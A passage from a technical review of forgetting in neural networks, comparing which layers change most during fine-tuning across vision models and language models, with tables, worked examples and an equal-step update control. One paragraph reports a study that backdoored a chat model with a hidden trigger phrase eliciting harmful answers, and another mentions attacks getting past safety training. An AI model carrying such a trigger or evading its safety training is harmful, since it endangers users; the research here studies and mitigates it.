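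During the collapse, the final activity for all the old facts in A moved by nearly the same amount in the same direction. Because the head is linear, such a shift changes the score of any given answer equally for every old fact. For example, if the right answer to an old question scores 5 and the best answer from the new half scores 2, a shift that adds 4 to the new half's answers makes the wrong answer win by 6 to 5. Subtracting the common shift from the scores removed the collapse, leaving only the slow decline. Palit and colleagues attribute that decline to changes specific to each fact, which they regard as real forgetting.

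The shift receded only when it stopped helping the new task. In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, old facts came back by themselves when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. When the new facts linked real products to their makers, recall of the old ones kept declining, probably because a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest single direction from the update of each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model tested.

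### Words that the new data never use

As the freezing tests in *A Deafening Silence* showed, much of a language model's forgetting can come from the head's rows of weights for words that are rare in the new data. The paper's explanation is a gradient that always points the same way. If h is the final activity and p the probability the model gives a word, the gradient for that word's row is

(p − 1)h if the word comes next, and p·h if it does not.

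The output weights of a word that never appears in the new data receive only the gradient p·h, so each step lowers the word's score. This gradient is tiny because p is tiny, but Adam divides by gradient size, so a small, steady gradient still produces a nearly full step. The input embedding of an absent word gets no gradient, which explains why freezing the input table made almost no difference.

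Adam adds a small constant, ε, to its divisor to prevent division by zero. A parameter whose typical gradient size is s keeps about s/(s + ε) of its full step. For s = 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly typical of the output table, the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves 83% of the step, and an ε of 10⁻⁴ leaves 0.05%. The researchers raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone while they trained models of up to 12 billion parameters on Korean text. In seven of eight models, this removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting, and the models learned no less Korean on average. The eighth, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its best learning rate. The benefit was unreliable for Pythia-410M. When the researchers did six runs instead of three, two of the runs recovered little and learned less Korean.

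Attempts to repair the models after training failed. The rows of absent words had moved largely in one shared direction, but removing part of that movement reversed less than 5% of the forgetting at best, and removing all of it damaged the new learning. Removing only the movement outside that direction made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse, apparently because it included adjustments that compensated for the shared drift.

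This result is some evidence against the idea that the old task survives intact behind a misaligned head, since restoring the head's weights should then help. The test isn't conclusive, because these edits only rescaled or removed changes to the head, whereas a probe retrains it on old text. But the result suggests that the head and the rest of the network adapt to each other, so restoring only one of them isn't enough.

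Where forgetting occurs also depends on the new data. When the researchers trained two Pythia models on English instructions, whose vocabulary was familiar, freezing the whole output table removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Freezing the feed-forward layers inside the network removed 28% in one model and 40% in the other, but also somewhat reduced learning. In a test with Korean, freezing the bottom six blocks of Qwen2.5-0.5B slightly increased forgetting and cut new learning by 11%. Zheng and colleagues' remedy thus failed when the new text left much of the old vocabulary unused, although it had worked when the old and new tasks contained similar questions in the same language.

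### The objection that unusable knowledge is lost knowledge

A person who asks a network to sort cats from deer gets wrong answers whether or not the information survives inside it. Nearly all the recoveries described here need old-task examples to train a probe, fit a linear map or run a recovery pass, and anyone who has those examples could have used them for replay. The exception is Palit and colleagues' method, which removes one direction from each update and needs only the weights before and after training. It also makes the model lose some of its new facts.

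A good probe score may not show that the network kept anything from the old task. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) point out that a probe often does well on a task before the network has trained on it, because earlier tasks taught useful general features. They therefore divide the accuracy lost after a task by the accuracy gained while learning it. If training on a task raises the probe's accuracy from 60% to 75%, and later tasks lower it to 61%, the probe has lost 14 of the 15 points it gained, or 93%.

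Hess and colleagues trained a network on a sequence of small image tasks with five classes each, and found that the last representation lost almost everything it had gained from a task, much as the output did. The first few tasks seemed to be exceptions. To see why, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. By the end, a probe for the missing task worked nearly as well on this network as on the one that had learned the task, so what survived in the first network was mostly what it could have learned from the other tasks.

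Features for whiskers and antlers might therefore survive a swap of neurons but fade during the training that follows. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* tested this in a vision transformer trained on five CIFAR-10 tasks of two classes, with a separate head for each task. The researchers estimated where the features important to each task had moved and built a new head to match. It restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped on the others. They attribute most of the remaining loss to features that had shrunk as newer tasks took up more of the network's capacity. Their estimates covered only a few features per task, so a freshly trained probe might have recovered more.

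## The view that the place of greatest change depends on the network and the task

Some researchers doubt that late layers change most as a general rule, which all the explanations so far assume. In their experiments, which layers change most, or most need to change, depends on how the new task differs from the old one, the number of classes, and the size of the network. If they are right, the pattern that Ramasesh and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is one case among several.

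### Which parameters move most between tasks

Zhao and colleagues tracked the parameters of an 11-layer VGG, an 18-layer ResNet and a small fully connected network as each learned new classes in stages with a single shared head. Among the convolutional layers, those nearest the input changed most, but the output layer changed even more. In the ResNet, the largest changes were in batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity. Its running averages of each channel's mean and variance changed more than any other group.

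Zhao and colleagues found the same ranking on a set of medical images and when they added replay. The ranking changed when the classes stayed fixed and only the style of the pictures varied, with the output layer moving no more than the first convolutional layer. They conclude that how much a parameter moves depends on how close it is to what has changed, so new classes affect the output end most and a new style of picture affects the input end.

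Their measure has two weaknesses as a guide to where a network learns. The stored averages follow the data, so they shift when the new pictures are brighter, for example, even if no weight has changed. The measure also averages over a layer's parameters, which favours small layers. Suppose each of 1,000 weights in an early layer moves by 0.01, and each of a million weights in a late layer moves by 0.002. The early layer's average change is five times larger, but the distance between old and new weights (the square root of the summed squared changes) is about 0.32 for the early layer and 2 for the late one.

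A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the sensitive parameters matter. A ResNet that learned CIFAR-10 with replay from a store of 200 photographs reached 45.7% accuracy across all classes. Zhao and colleagues then retrained only the most sensitive groups, well under 1% of the parameters, on stored photographs, and accuracy rose to 57.7%. Much of that gain may come from the head, since a shared head is biased towards the newest classes. In a variant without replay during the main training, leaving the head out of the retraining made accuracy much worse. When only the style of the pictures changed, retraining the head helped no more than retraining other parts.

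The same variant did best when the retraining also included the third of the ResNet's four convolutional blocks. Adding the fourth, which changed least, lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the fourth block's parameters are common to all the tasks. But the drop may instead come from overfitting, because that block holds three-quarters of the network's parameters and the retraining used only a few hundred photographs.

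### An objection to the freezing tests

Zhao and colleagues use their ranking to reinterpret the freezing experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues. They argue that freezing the early stages did little harm to performance on the new task because the unfrozen part always included the output layer and many batch-normalisation parameters, which are the most sensitive to a change of task.

The head could always adapt, but the experiment could hardly have frozen it, because the new task's head in the CIFAR-10 networks starts from random weights. The objection also doesn't apply to the CKA and reset results, which came from networks in which every layer trained. And it relies on how far parameters moved, although a parameter can move a long way without the new task needing it to.

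### Which block is worth retraining

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, asked which part of a trained network is best to retrain when its data change. They took networks trained on a large dataset, retrained one block at a time on a small sample of altered data with the rest frozen, and compared the results with retraining the whole network.

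They grouped the alterations by where in the network they expected the effect to fall. Some corrupted the photographs with noise, blur or frost. Others kept the classes but changed their members, so that "vegetables" meant different vegetables. A third group changed how features relate to labels. In the simplest of these, they reversed the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and class 1 became class 8. In the other two, the original photographs had linked the label to something irrelevant, such as a bird's type to its background or a person's hair colour to gender, and the new sample broke the link. Accuracy on the altered data, in per cent, was:

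| Altered data | Best place to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| 17 animal classes, new members | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| 30 broad classes, new members | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10, labels reversed | Output layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
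| Birds, background link broken | Output layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| Hair colour, gender link broken | Output layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Retraining the best single block beat retraining the whole network every time, although the 0.4-point gap on the animal classes is within the noise. The best block to retrain moved from the input end to the output end as the alteration did.

Lee and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they added random noise to the weights of one block of a 26-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained one block at a time. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 68.8% for the second block, 48.0% for the third and 33.7% for the output layer. When the noise was in the output layer, retraining the third block worked about as well (92.0%) as retraining the output layer itself (91.8%).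 A block can adjust its activity to suit a faulty layer after it, but it has trouble recovering information lost in a faulty layer before it.

The gradients also indicated which block was damaged, since they were larger relative to the size of the weights in the noisy block than elsewhere. This result comes closest to showing where a network would change most if every layer were free to change, because the study's other results show only where change is most useful.

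These results are limited evidence about forgetting, because Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the altered data and not on the original data. They used small samples, such as 1,000 corrupted photographs for CIFAR-10, and the first block's advantage there shrank as they added more. The advantage of retraining only some blocks also depended on the optimiser. In a vision transformer trained with plain gradient descent on satellite images from a new region, retraining the last three blocks gave 44.9% accuracy, against 38.9% for the whole network. In a larger transformer trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, retraining the whole network was best, at 52.9% against 52.4%.

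Even so, this pattern may explain why the late layers changed most in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ramasesh and colleagues. Going from cats and deer to ships and trucks changes the classes and the high-level features, but the photographs are of the same kind and quality. If the new task had instead used the old classes with heavy noise added to the images, the early layers might have changed most.

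### Why the source of the change matters

A network with two layers of one neuron each shows why a new task can require changing a particular layer. Let the output be v × max(bx, 0), where b is the early layer's weight and v is the last layer's. With b = 1 and v = 1, an input of 2 gives 2. Suppose a corruption flips the sign of every input. The early layer now receives −2 and outputs 0, so the network outputs 0 whatever the value of v. Changing b to −1 restores the output of 2. Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same but the correct answer becomes −2. The early layer cannot output a negative number, so no value of b gives −2 while v is positive, but setting v to −1 does. Lee and colleagues prove general versions of both cases for two-layer networks.

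They also prove that retraining the whole network can cause forgetting that retraining only the first layer avoids. Suppose a network computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃), and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃. In the old data x₃ was always 0, so training on that data left v = 1 and b = (1, 1, 0), which gives the correct answer for every old example. In the few new examples, only x₁ and x₃ happen to vary.

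If only b trains, b₃ rises to 3 and the network is correct on every input. If v trains as well, gradient descent with very small steps ends near v = 1.78 and b = (0.56, 1, 1.69). The network is then correct on the new examples, since 1.78 × 0.56 is about 1 and 1.78 × 1.69 is about 3. But an old example with x₂ = 1 and the other inputs at 0 now gives 1.78 instead of 1, because the late weight v grew to help fit x₃ and x₂ was missing from the new sample.

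### Late layers that serve either task

The swapping experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on whether late layers are specific to one task. In the 19-layer VGG of Masarczyk and colleagues, swapping the late layers harmed neither the old task nor the new one, where accuracy was 93.9% with the new late layers and 93.7% with the old ones. They chose where the late layers begin by training a linear probe on every layer and finding the first whose accuracy came close to the network's own, with a threshold of 95% or 98%.

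So the new task's changes to the late weights did not affect performance on the old task. Any harmful change in this network's late activity on old photographs came from the early layers, which had altered the late layers' inputs. Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that in some settings the early layers cause forgetting and the late ones do not.

They also measured how much of the old task a newly trained classifier could recover once the early layers had learned the new task. They tried it after the old late layers and directly after the early layers, and Harun and colleagues repeated the test on their ResNet. Old-task accuracy, in per cent, was:

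| New-task early layers, followed by | VGG, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 32-pixel ImageNet | ResNet, 224-pixel ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New late layers, no retraining | 50.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Old late layers, retrained | 56.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 |
| No late layers, retrained | 74.4 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

In the VGG, the early layers still carried much information about the old classes, but a linear classifier could not recover most of it after the late layers. Masarczyk and colleagues had found that these late layers compress activity into about as many dimensions as there are classes. This does not harm the classes the network is learning, but it can discard information that distinguishes other classes. Shorter VGGs, without most of the compressing layers, reached similar accuracy and forgot significantly less. Late layers can therefore make forgetting worse without storing anything about a particular task.

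The number of classes matters for the same reason. Late layers trained on three classes did badly on a task with seven because they had learned to separate only three, while layers trained on seven also worked on the task with three. This held whichever task came first.

Masarczyk and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Ramasesh and colleagues to network width. Ramasesh and colleagues used a VGG with a quarter of the usual number of channels, which leaves less spare capacity. Masarczyk and colleagues reran the swaps at a quarter, the full and twice the usual width, and the results differed. But in their own measurements, narrowing a 19-layer VGG to a quarter of its width moved the end of the feature-building part only from the seventh layer to the eighth. The earlier VGG was also shallow, which probably contributed to the disagreement.

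### Late layers that serve only one task

In the 18-layer ResNet of Harun and colleagues, the same replacement of new late layers with old ones lowered old-task accuracy by 20 points or more. It lowered new-task accuracy even further, from 68.2% to 23.8% on small photographs and from 78.0% to 46.1% on large ones. The retraining test also gave the opposite result, with the old late layers improving a new classifier's accuracy on the old task by about 5 or 6 points in each case.

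Part of the loss from swapping may come from the mismatch that also complicates the reset experiments, since the new late layers learned on top of new early layers. In the VGG, the early and late layers worked together anyway. The retraining test reduces this problem because a new classifier can adjust to some of the mismatch, and in that test the ResNet's old late layers still did better. The ResNet's late layers therefore seem to contribute something to the task, though less than the swaps alone suggest.

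### What differs between the two experiments

The experiments differ in several ways. The VGG learned five classes per task, while the ResNet learned fifty. Only the ResNet has shortcut connections. The layers counted as late were more than half of the VGG but the last three or four of the ResNet. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time in a swap experiment.

Image resolution alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the ResNet's late layers were also specific to their task on CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide. The swap reduced performance less with 224-pixel photographs than with 32-pixel ones, but the late part was also one layer shorter with the larger photographs.

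The number of classes is a better candidate. In a separate survey, Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks and ran 8,604 linear probes to learn when late layers compress activity in the way Masarczyk and colleagues describe. For each network, they trained probes on unfamiliar datasets and divided the accuracy at the last layer before the head by the accuracy at the best layer. For example, if the best layer gives 50% and the last gives 40%, the network retains 80%. They counted anything below 80% as strong compression and found it in 39 of the 64 networks. Four networks showed almost no compression.

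Training on more classes raised this score more than any other change tested. This was not just an effect of having more data, because when 11-layer VGGs were trained on 10,000 photographs drawn from 10, 50 or 100 classes, the compression weakened as the number of classes rose. Adding photographs while keeping 100 classes had a relatively small effect. Data augmentation raised the average score from 64% to 78%, while greater depth lowered it from 89% in an 11-layer VGG to 69% in a 17-layer one. Every network trained on CIFAR compressed its late activity, but of eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, only the two ResNet-50s did so, and weakly.

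This suggests that the late layers of a deep network trained on a few classes of tiny photographs do little, so it matters little which task they learned last. With fifty classes to distinguish, the late layers do more, and what they do may differ between tasks. The survey measured transfer to unfamiliar data, not forgetting, so it offers a plausible explanation for why the swap experiments disagree but doesn't prove it.

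### Middle layers in language models

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which layers fine-tuning would affect most before doing any fine-tuning. They ran prompts through a model and recorded every layer's activity at the last token of each prompt. They then averaged each layer's CKA with its neighbours on either side. A low average means that activity changes a lot around that layer. In the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the lowest averages were between the 8th and 14th layers, and activity changed little beyond the 15th.

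They then fine-tuned the model and restored the old weights in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that fine-tuning had affected most were those whose restoration raised the loss on the new task most, and these were largely the layers with the lowest CKA averages. For the chat model, the rank correlation between CKA average and rise in loss was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. A value of −1 means that the two orderings are exact opposites. For four other instruction-tuned models, the correlation was between −0.51 and −0.97. For the original LLaMA-2-7B, before its chat training, the link was weak or absent, with correlations from −0.31 to 0.15.

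Liu and colleagues also found that the most affected layers were much the same whichever dataset the model learned. This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the best layer to retrain depended on the kind of change in the data. Both findings can be right, because Liu and colleagues used instructions, questions and mathematics problems, all in the form of text that a chat model already handles, whereas Lee and colleagues chose changes that would affect different parts of a network.

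Liu and colleagues also showed that freezing the layers they had identified limits what a model learns. They fine-tuned the chat model on examples in which a hidden trigger phrase led to harmful answers. The model then gave seriously harmful answers to 35% of test requests. Freezing the five layers with the lowest CKA averages reduced this to 9%, while freezing the five with the highest reduced it to 18%. So the middle layers mattered more, but the layers they had expected to matter least also contributed.

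The CKA scores compare different layers of one model, and the restoration test measures loss on the new task. None of these tests compares a layer's activity before and after fine-tuning, so the result is compatible with late representations changing most, as Billa found in BERT and GPT-2. However, it conflicts with the block-swapping experiment described earlier from *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, in which exchanging the middle layers did the least harm.

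In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) trained Llama3-8B on eight language tasks in sequence and plotted the activity of its intermediate and upper layers in two dimensions before and after training. Full fine-tuning disrupted the pattern in the intermediate layers, and the upper layers then separated the tasks less well. The researchers regard the damage in the upper layers as a consequence of the damage in the intermediate layers, which would mean the upper layers inherited the change.

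The plots come from a study of a method that trains only 0.1% of the parameters, chosen for their importance to the new task. The method kept the tasks clearly separate in both sets of layers and preserved much more of the model's earlier ability than full fine-tuning did. After training on the eight tasks in one order, the fully fine-tuned model solved none of 164 programming problems, while the better of two versions of the method solved 32%.

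The two versions score a parameter's importance differently. One averages its squared gradient over the new examples. The other divides the size of the average gradient by the square root of that average square, which favors parameters whose gradients have the same sign across examples. If three examples give one parameter gradients of 1, 1 and 1 and another 3, −3 and 0, the squared version scores the second parameter higher (6 against 1), and the other version scores the first higher (1 against 0). Both versions selected mainly parameters in the higher layers and avoided the intermediate layers, but the squared version also selected some in the lower layers.

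Wang and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layers hold the core of what the model learned in pretraining. The choice of parameters doesn't show that, because both scores use gradients from the new task alone. A parameter may score low because changing it wouldn't help with the new task. The evidence that the intermediate layers are disrupted is also weak. It comes from a two-dimensional picture of one model, with no measurement for each layer. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make groups look more mixed or more separate than they are.

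## Does the pattern remain when every layer gets updates of equal size?

If late layers change most only because they get larger updates, the pattern should disappear when every layer gets updates of the same relative size. Billa tested this on language models, but the suspicion that update size explains the pattern is older. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer model BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and identifying the grammatical links between words. They then compared each layer's activity on 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning. Using a method related to CKA, they tabulated the similarity of every pair of tokens in the original and fine-tuned models and correlated the two tables.

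Most of the change was near the output, but where it began depended on the task. On sentence inference, the second-to-last layer's activity still had a similarity score of 0.84 with its activity before the model learned the task. On question answering, activity barely changed up to layer 7 and then changed steeply, while on grammar it began to change at layers 4 and 5. Merchant and colleagues suggested that vanishing gradients might explain the general pattern, since they would cause the layers closest to the loss to change most. They could not separate that effect from the demands of the tasks.

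Some layers can get much larger updates than others. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that had learned to predict orbits and was then fine-tuned on a narrower task. The weights of its early blocks changed by less than 2% of their size, and those of its deep blocks by more than 10%. The paper takes this as a sign that fine-tuning overwrote the model's knowledge of physics in the deep blocks. But a layer whose weights move five times as far may show a larger change in activity regardless of what it had stored.

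### The pattern in fifteen language models

Billa did 240 fine-tuning runs on fifteen models, which had from just over 100 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the data came from nine small models: three versions of BERT, four transformers that predict the next word (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and CodeGen), the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. Mamba and RWKV read text in order and update a running memory, whereas a transformer uses attention to look back at individual words. Billa also tested six larger versions of OPT and Pythia to check whether the results held at larger scale.

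Each model trained on Wikipedia sentences with four or five objectives. Some objectives were close to what the model had learned in pretraining, such as filling in masked words or predicting the next one. Others were contrastive, which means they train a model to produce similar activations for two versions of the same sentence and different activations for different sentences. Every objective used the model's existing head or no head. This avoids a weakness of the CIFAR-10 experiments, where a new head with random weights sent the first error signals into the late layers.

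Billa recorded activity on 290 fixed inputs at seven depths, from 10% of the way through the network to the last layer, and measured change with CKA and with Procrustes distance. To compute the Procrustes distance, one centres both sets of activations, scales each to an overall size of 1, and rotates or reflects the new set until it lies as close as possible to the old one. The distance is what remains:

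Δ = ‖X − YR‖

where R is the best rotation. It is 0 when the two sets differ only by rotation and scale, and √2, about 1.41, when they have nothing in common. In the earlier example with two cats and two deer, silencing one of the two neurons gives a distance of 0.77, while 1 − CKA is 0.29.

The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances is positive if change tends to rise towards the output. It was positive in 189 of the 190 ordinary runs, which include runs with LoRA or with some parameters frozen. The exception was CodeGen on a contrastive objective with its normalisation parameters frozen, which had a slope of −0.03. All the larger models had positive slopes too. On next-word prediction, OPT's slope stayed between 0.18 and 0.22 from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Mamba and RWKV had steeper slopes than most of the small transformers, so the pattern does not depend on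 attention.

The slope can be positive even when the last layer did not change most. When Pythia-160m was trained on the contrastive objective SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at the first depth, about 1.15 through the middle and 0.57 at the end. The fitted line rises because the first point is so low.

Models also differ in how much of the change falls in the last layer. Averaged over objectives and ordinary training methods, the last of the seven depths accounts for 41% of the total CKA change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 57% in RWKV, 69% in Mamba and 98% in GPT-2. These shares depend on the measure. In OPT-125m, trained on next-word prediction, the last layer accounts for all of the CKA change but only 56% of the Procrustes change, because CKA barely detects the small shifts in lower layers.

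### How the equal-step control works

The control leaves the optimiser alone and corrects its result after every step:

1. Sort the parameters into groups, one for each layer and one for everything else, such as the embeddings.
2. Save a copy of all the parameters.
3. Let the optimiser, a version of Adam, take its normal step.
4. For each group, measure the size of the step, ‖ΔW‖, and the size of the weights before it, ‖W‖.
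5. Stretch or shrink the step so that ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ is exactly 0.001, keeping its direction.

Suppose a late layer has weights of size 50 and takes a step of 0.2, while an early layer has weights of size 40 and takes a step of 0.01. The control cuts the late step to 0.05 and raises the early one to 0.04, so that each layer moves by 0.1% of the size of its weights.

Engineers already used this kind of rescaling to make training more stable. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes one such method, LARS, which makes each layer's update proportional to the size of its weights so that layers with unusually large gradients don't get oversized updates. Billa uses the same ratio of update size to weight size as a diagnostic.

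Adam already evens out update sizes to some extent because it divides out gradient size. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) treats every component of an Adam update as close to plus or minus the learning rate. But the size of an update relative to the layer's weights still depends on how large those weights are, and the control holds this relative size fixed.

### What happened to the slopes

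Billa applied the control to five transformers of two designs. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. In a sequential block, the feed-forward part reads the activity after attention has added its result. In a parallel block, both parts read the same activity and the block adds up their results. If x is the activity entering the block, A is attention and F is the feed-forward part, the outputs are

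sequential: x + A(x) + F(x + A(x))

parallel: x + A(x) + F(x)

The slopes on the objective each model had learned in pretraining, which is filling in masked words for BERT and predicting the next word for the others, were:

| Model | Blocks | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
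| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |

With equal-sized updates, the slope remained in all three sequential models, shrank by two-fifths in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia. Larger updates to the late layers therefore can't fully explain the pattern in the sequential models or CodeGen.

In Pythia, the distance rose from 0.37 at the first depth to 0.96 at 40% of the way through, then fell to 0.48 at the end. A straight line fitted to distances that rise and then fall can be flat, so the zero for Pythia doesn't mean that every depth changed equally.

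The control also evened out the other profiles more than their slopes show. BERT's last layer changed five times as much as its first measured depth in ordinary training, but less than twice as much with equal steps. The ratio fell from about ten to four in GPT-2 and from forty to four in OPT. The slopes stayed high partly because the control increased change everywhere. Billa chose the figure of 0.001 to give about as much change as ordinary training, but the distances in the published profiles add up to between two and five times as much on these objectives. Update size appears to explain a good part of the contrast between early and late layers in these models, but some contrast remains when the updates are equal in size.

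Ordinary training also differed from the equal-step control in its learning rate, which fell by 5% with each layer down from the output, so the bottom layer of the 24-layer GPT-2 trained at less than a third of the top layer's rate. These lower rates contributed little to the slope that the control removed, because Billa also ran ordinary training with one rate for all layers, and lines fitted to those profiles have slopes of 0.26, 0.22, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.13, in the order of the table. BERT also trained for three passes through the data in the ordinary runs and only one with equal steps.

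### Why contrastive objectives broke the pattern

The control had a much more dramatic effect on the two contrastive objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins:

| Model | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal steps | Barlow Twins, ordinary | Barlow Twins, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.546 | 0.668 | 0.639 | 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | 0.332 | −0.233 | 0.304 | 0.348 |
| GPT-2 | 0.849 | −0.006 | 0.648 | 0.384 |
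| CodeGen-350M | 0.397 | −0.146 | 0.278 | −0.159 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.418 | −0.106 | 0.283 | −0.236 |

SimCSE lost its positive slope in all four models that predict the next word. Barlow Twins lost it only in the two with parallel blocks.

Billa attributes the collapse to tiny gradients in the early layers. Contrastive objectives produce almost no gradient there in next-word models, but the control still moves those layers by 0.1% per step, so it magnifies updates that are mostly noise. The profiles fit this explanation. In OPT trained with SimCSE, ordinary training barely changed the first depth (a distance of 0.009), while training with equal steps changed it by 1.19, close to the maximum of 1.41.

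The collapsed slope here probably means that the ordinary pattern came from the size of the updates, since the early layers had hardly moved. But the scrambled profile is weak evidence of where the network would learn the objective if the updates carried useful information at every depth.

With SimCSE, BERT's slope remains when the steps are equal, but it is weak evidence for the same reason. The distance was 0.51 at the first depth and between 1.02 and 1.26 at the other six. Nearly the whole network had changed about as much as the measure can show, so the slope comes mostly from the first point.

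### Larger models reverse the difference between designs

The results for small models suggest that a sequential design preserves the pattern and a parallel one does not. Billa repeated the control on next-word prediction at about ten times the size, keeping the number of steps and the number of sentences per step the same:

| Model | Blocks | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
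| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Pythia's slope rose from zero at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, which was higher than in its ordinary run. OPT's slope fell from 0.296 to 0.099, less than half its ordinary value, but was still positive. The block design therefore doesn't determine by itself whether the pattern remains. Two sizes per family are too few to tell whether the trend continues in larger models.

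### Steeper slopes for less familiar objectives

Billa also asked whether the slope depends on how much a new objective differs from the pretraining one. Before any fine-tuning, Billa ran the same batches of text through the model under both objectives and recorded the gradient of each loss with respect to the last layer's activations. The distance between the objectives was the Procrustes distance between the two sets of gradients, which is small when both objectives would push the activations in similar ways.

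In eight of the nine small models, the ranking of objectives by distance correlated positively with their ranking by slope in ordinary training. These correlations ranged from 0.40 in RWKV to 1.00 in RoBERTa and BERT-large, and the ninth model, CodeGen, had a correlation of −0.20. If distance and slope were unrelated, at least eight of the nine correlations would share a sign about 4% of the time. All nine correlations were positive when distance was instead based on the angle between the average gradients.

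In GPT-2, for example, the average slope was 0.47 for next-word prediction and 0.87 for SimCSE. BERT's steepest slope, 1.09, came from predicting whether one sentence follows another in a text, an objective already used in its pretraining. Its pretrained head classified 88% of the pairs as consecutive, although only half were, so nearly every example pushed the network in the same direction.

The steeper slope fits both views. If late layers hold what is specific to a task, a less familiar objective would have more to replace there. The view based on position also allows a less familiar task to cause larger changes overall, and the slope rises when the whole network changes more. BERT's slope doubled from 0.27 for masked words to 0.55 for SimCSE, and the distance at its last layer doubled too, from 0.33 to 0.66.

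The masked-word runs are harder to explain by task-specific storage. BERT had already learned to fill in masked words from books and English Wikipedia, and these runs used the same task on Wikipedia sentences. It had little new to store, yet the last layer still changed five times as much as the first measured depth.

### A surviving slope may be inherited

When a slope remains under equal updates, Billa takes this as evidence of structure in the network's representations that doesn't depend on update size. The way layers inherit change from earlier ones suggests that it isn't safe to conclude from this that the late layers store what the network has learned. In the earlier chain of three weights, equal updates produced a rising profile although no weight had a special role. Applying this to language models is an inference, because the published measurements don't separate each layer's own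 change from the change it inherits.

Making the updates equal in size may even increase the change that later layers inherit from earlier ones, because the early layers take larger steps than they normally would. GPT-2's slope rose from 0.513 to 0.605 with equal steps, which is consistent with this explanation.

In another of Billa's conditions, the bottom half of the layers was frozen, but activity there still changed, presumably because the embeddings below kept training. Between 10% and 40% of the depth, all within the frozen layers, the distance grew from 0.058 to 0.090 in BERT on masked words but shrank from 0.091 to 0.016 in GPT-2 on next-word prediction. Inherited change can therefore grow with depth in one model and shrink in another, so it may not explain every surviving slope.

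Layers that take equal steps can also end up at different distances from where they started. *Layer rotation* (2018), which introduced a similar control that fixes the angle by which each layer's weights turn at every step, points out that a layer whose steps swing back and forth ends up much closer to its starting point than one whose steps point in similar directions. A thousand steps of 0.1% add up to 100% of the weights' size if they all point the same way, but only about 3% if their directions are random. Late layers could therefore still move further even with equal-sized updates, if their gradients are more consistent.

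### A control that would separate the two

Separating a layer's own change from the change it inherits through its input requires running old weights on new inputs or new weights on old inputs, which Wu's recordings did not include. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) adds a third term for the change that occurs only when both the weights and the inputs are new. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, and training raises the weight to 3.3 and the input from 1 to 1.1. The output rises from 3 to 3.63. The new weight on the old input accounts for 0.3 of the rise, the old weight on the new input accounts for another 0.3, and the remaining 0.03 comes from the two changes together.

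Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) ran part of this comparison on chat models in *TuCo*. At each layer, they fed the same activity to the fine-tuned layer and its pretrained version and took the difference. In the example, the new input of 1.1 gives a difference of 3.63 − 3.3 = 0.33. They added up the differences over all the layers to measure how much fine-tuning contributed to a particular answer, and found a smaller contribution on prompts where attacks got past a model's safety training. Keeping the differences separate for each layer would instead show where a layer's own new weights change its activity most.

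Separating each layer's own change from the change it inherits from earlier layers would require no further training, only the saved models from the equal-step runs and a few extra passes over the inputs. If each layer's own change were about the same at every depth while the total still rose towards the output, the remaining increase would be inherited. If each layer's own change also rose towards the output, the late weights would be altering activity more than the early ones, even with steps of equal size.

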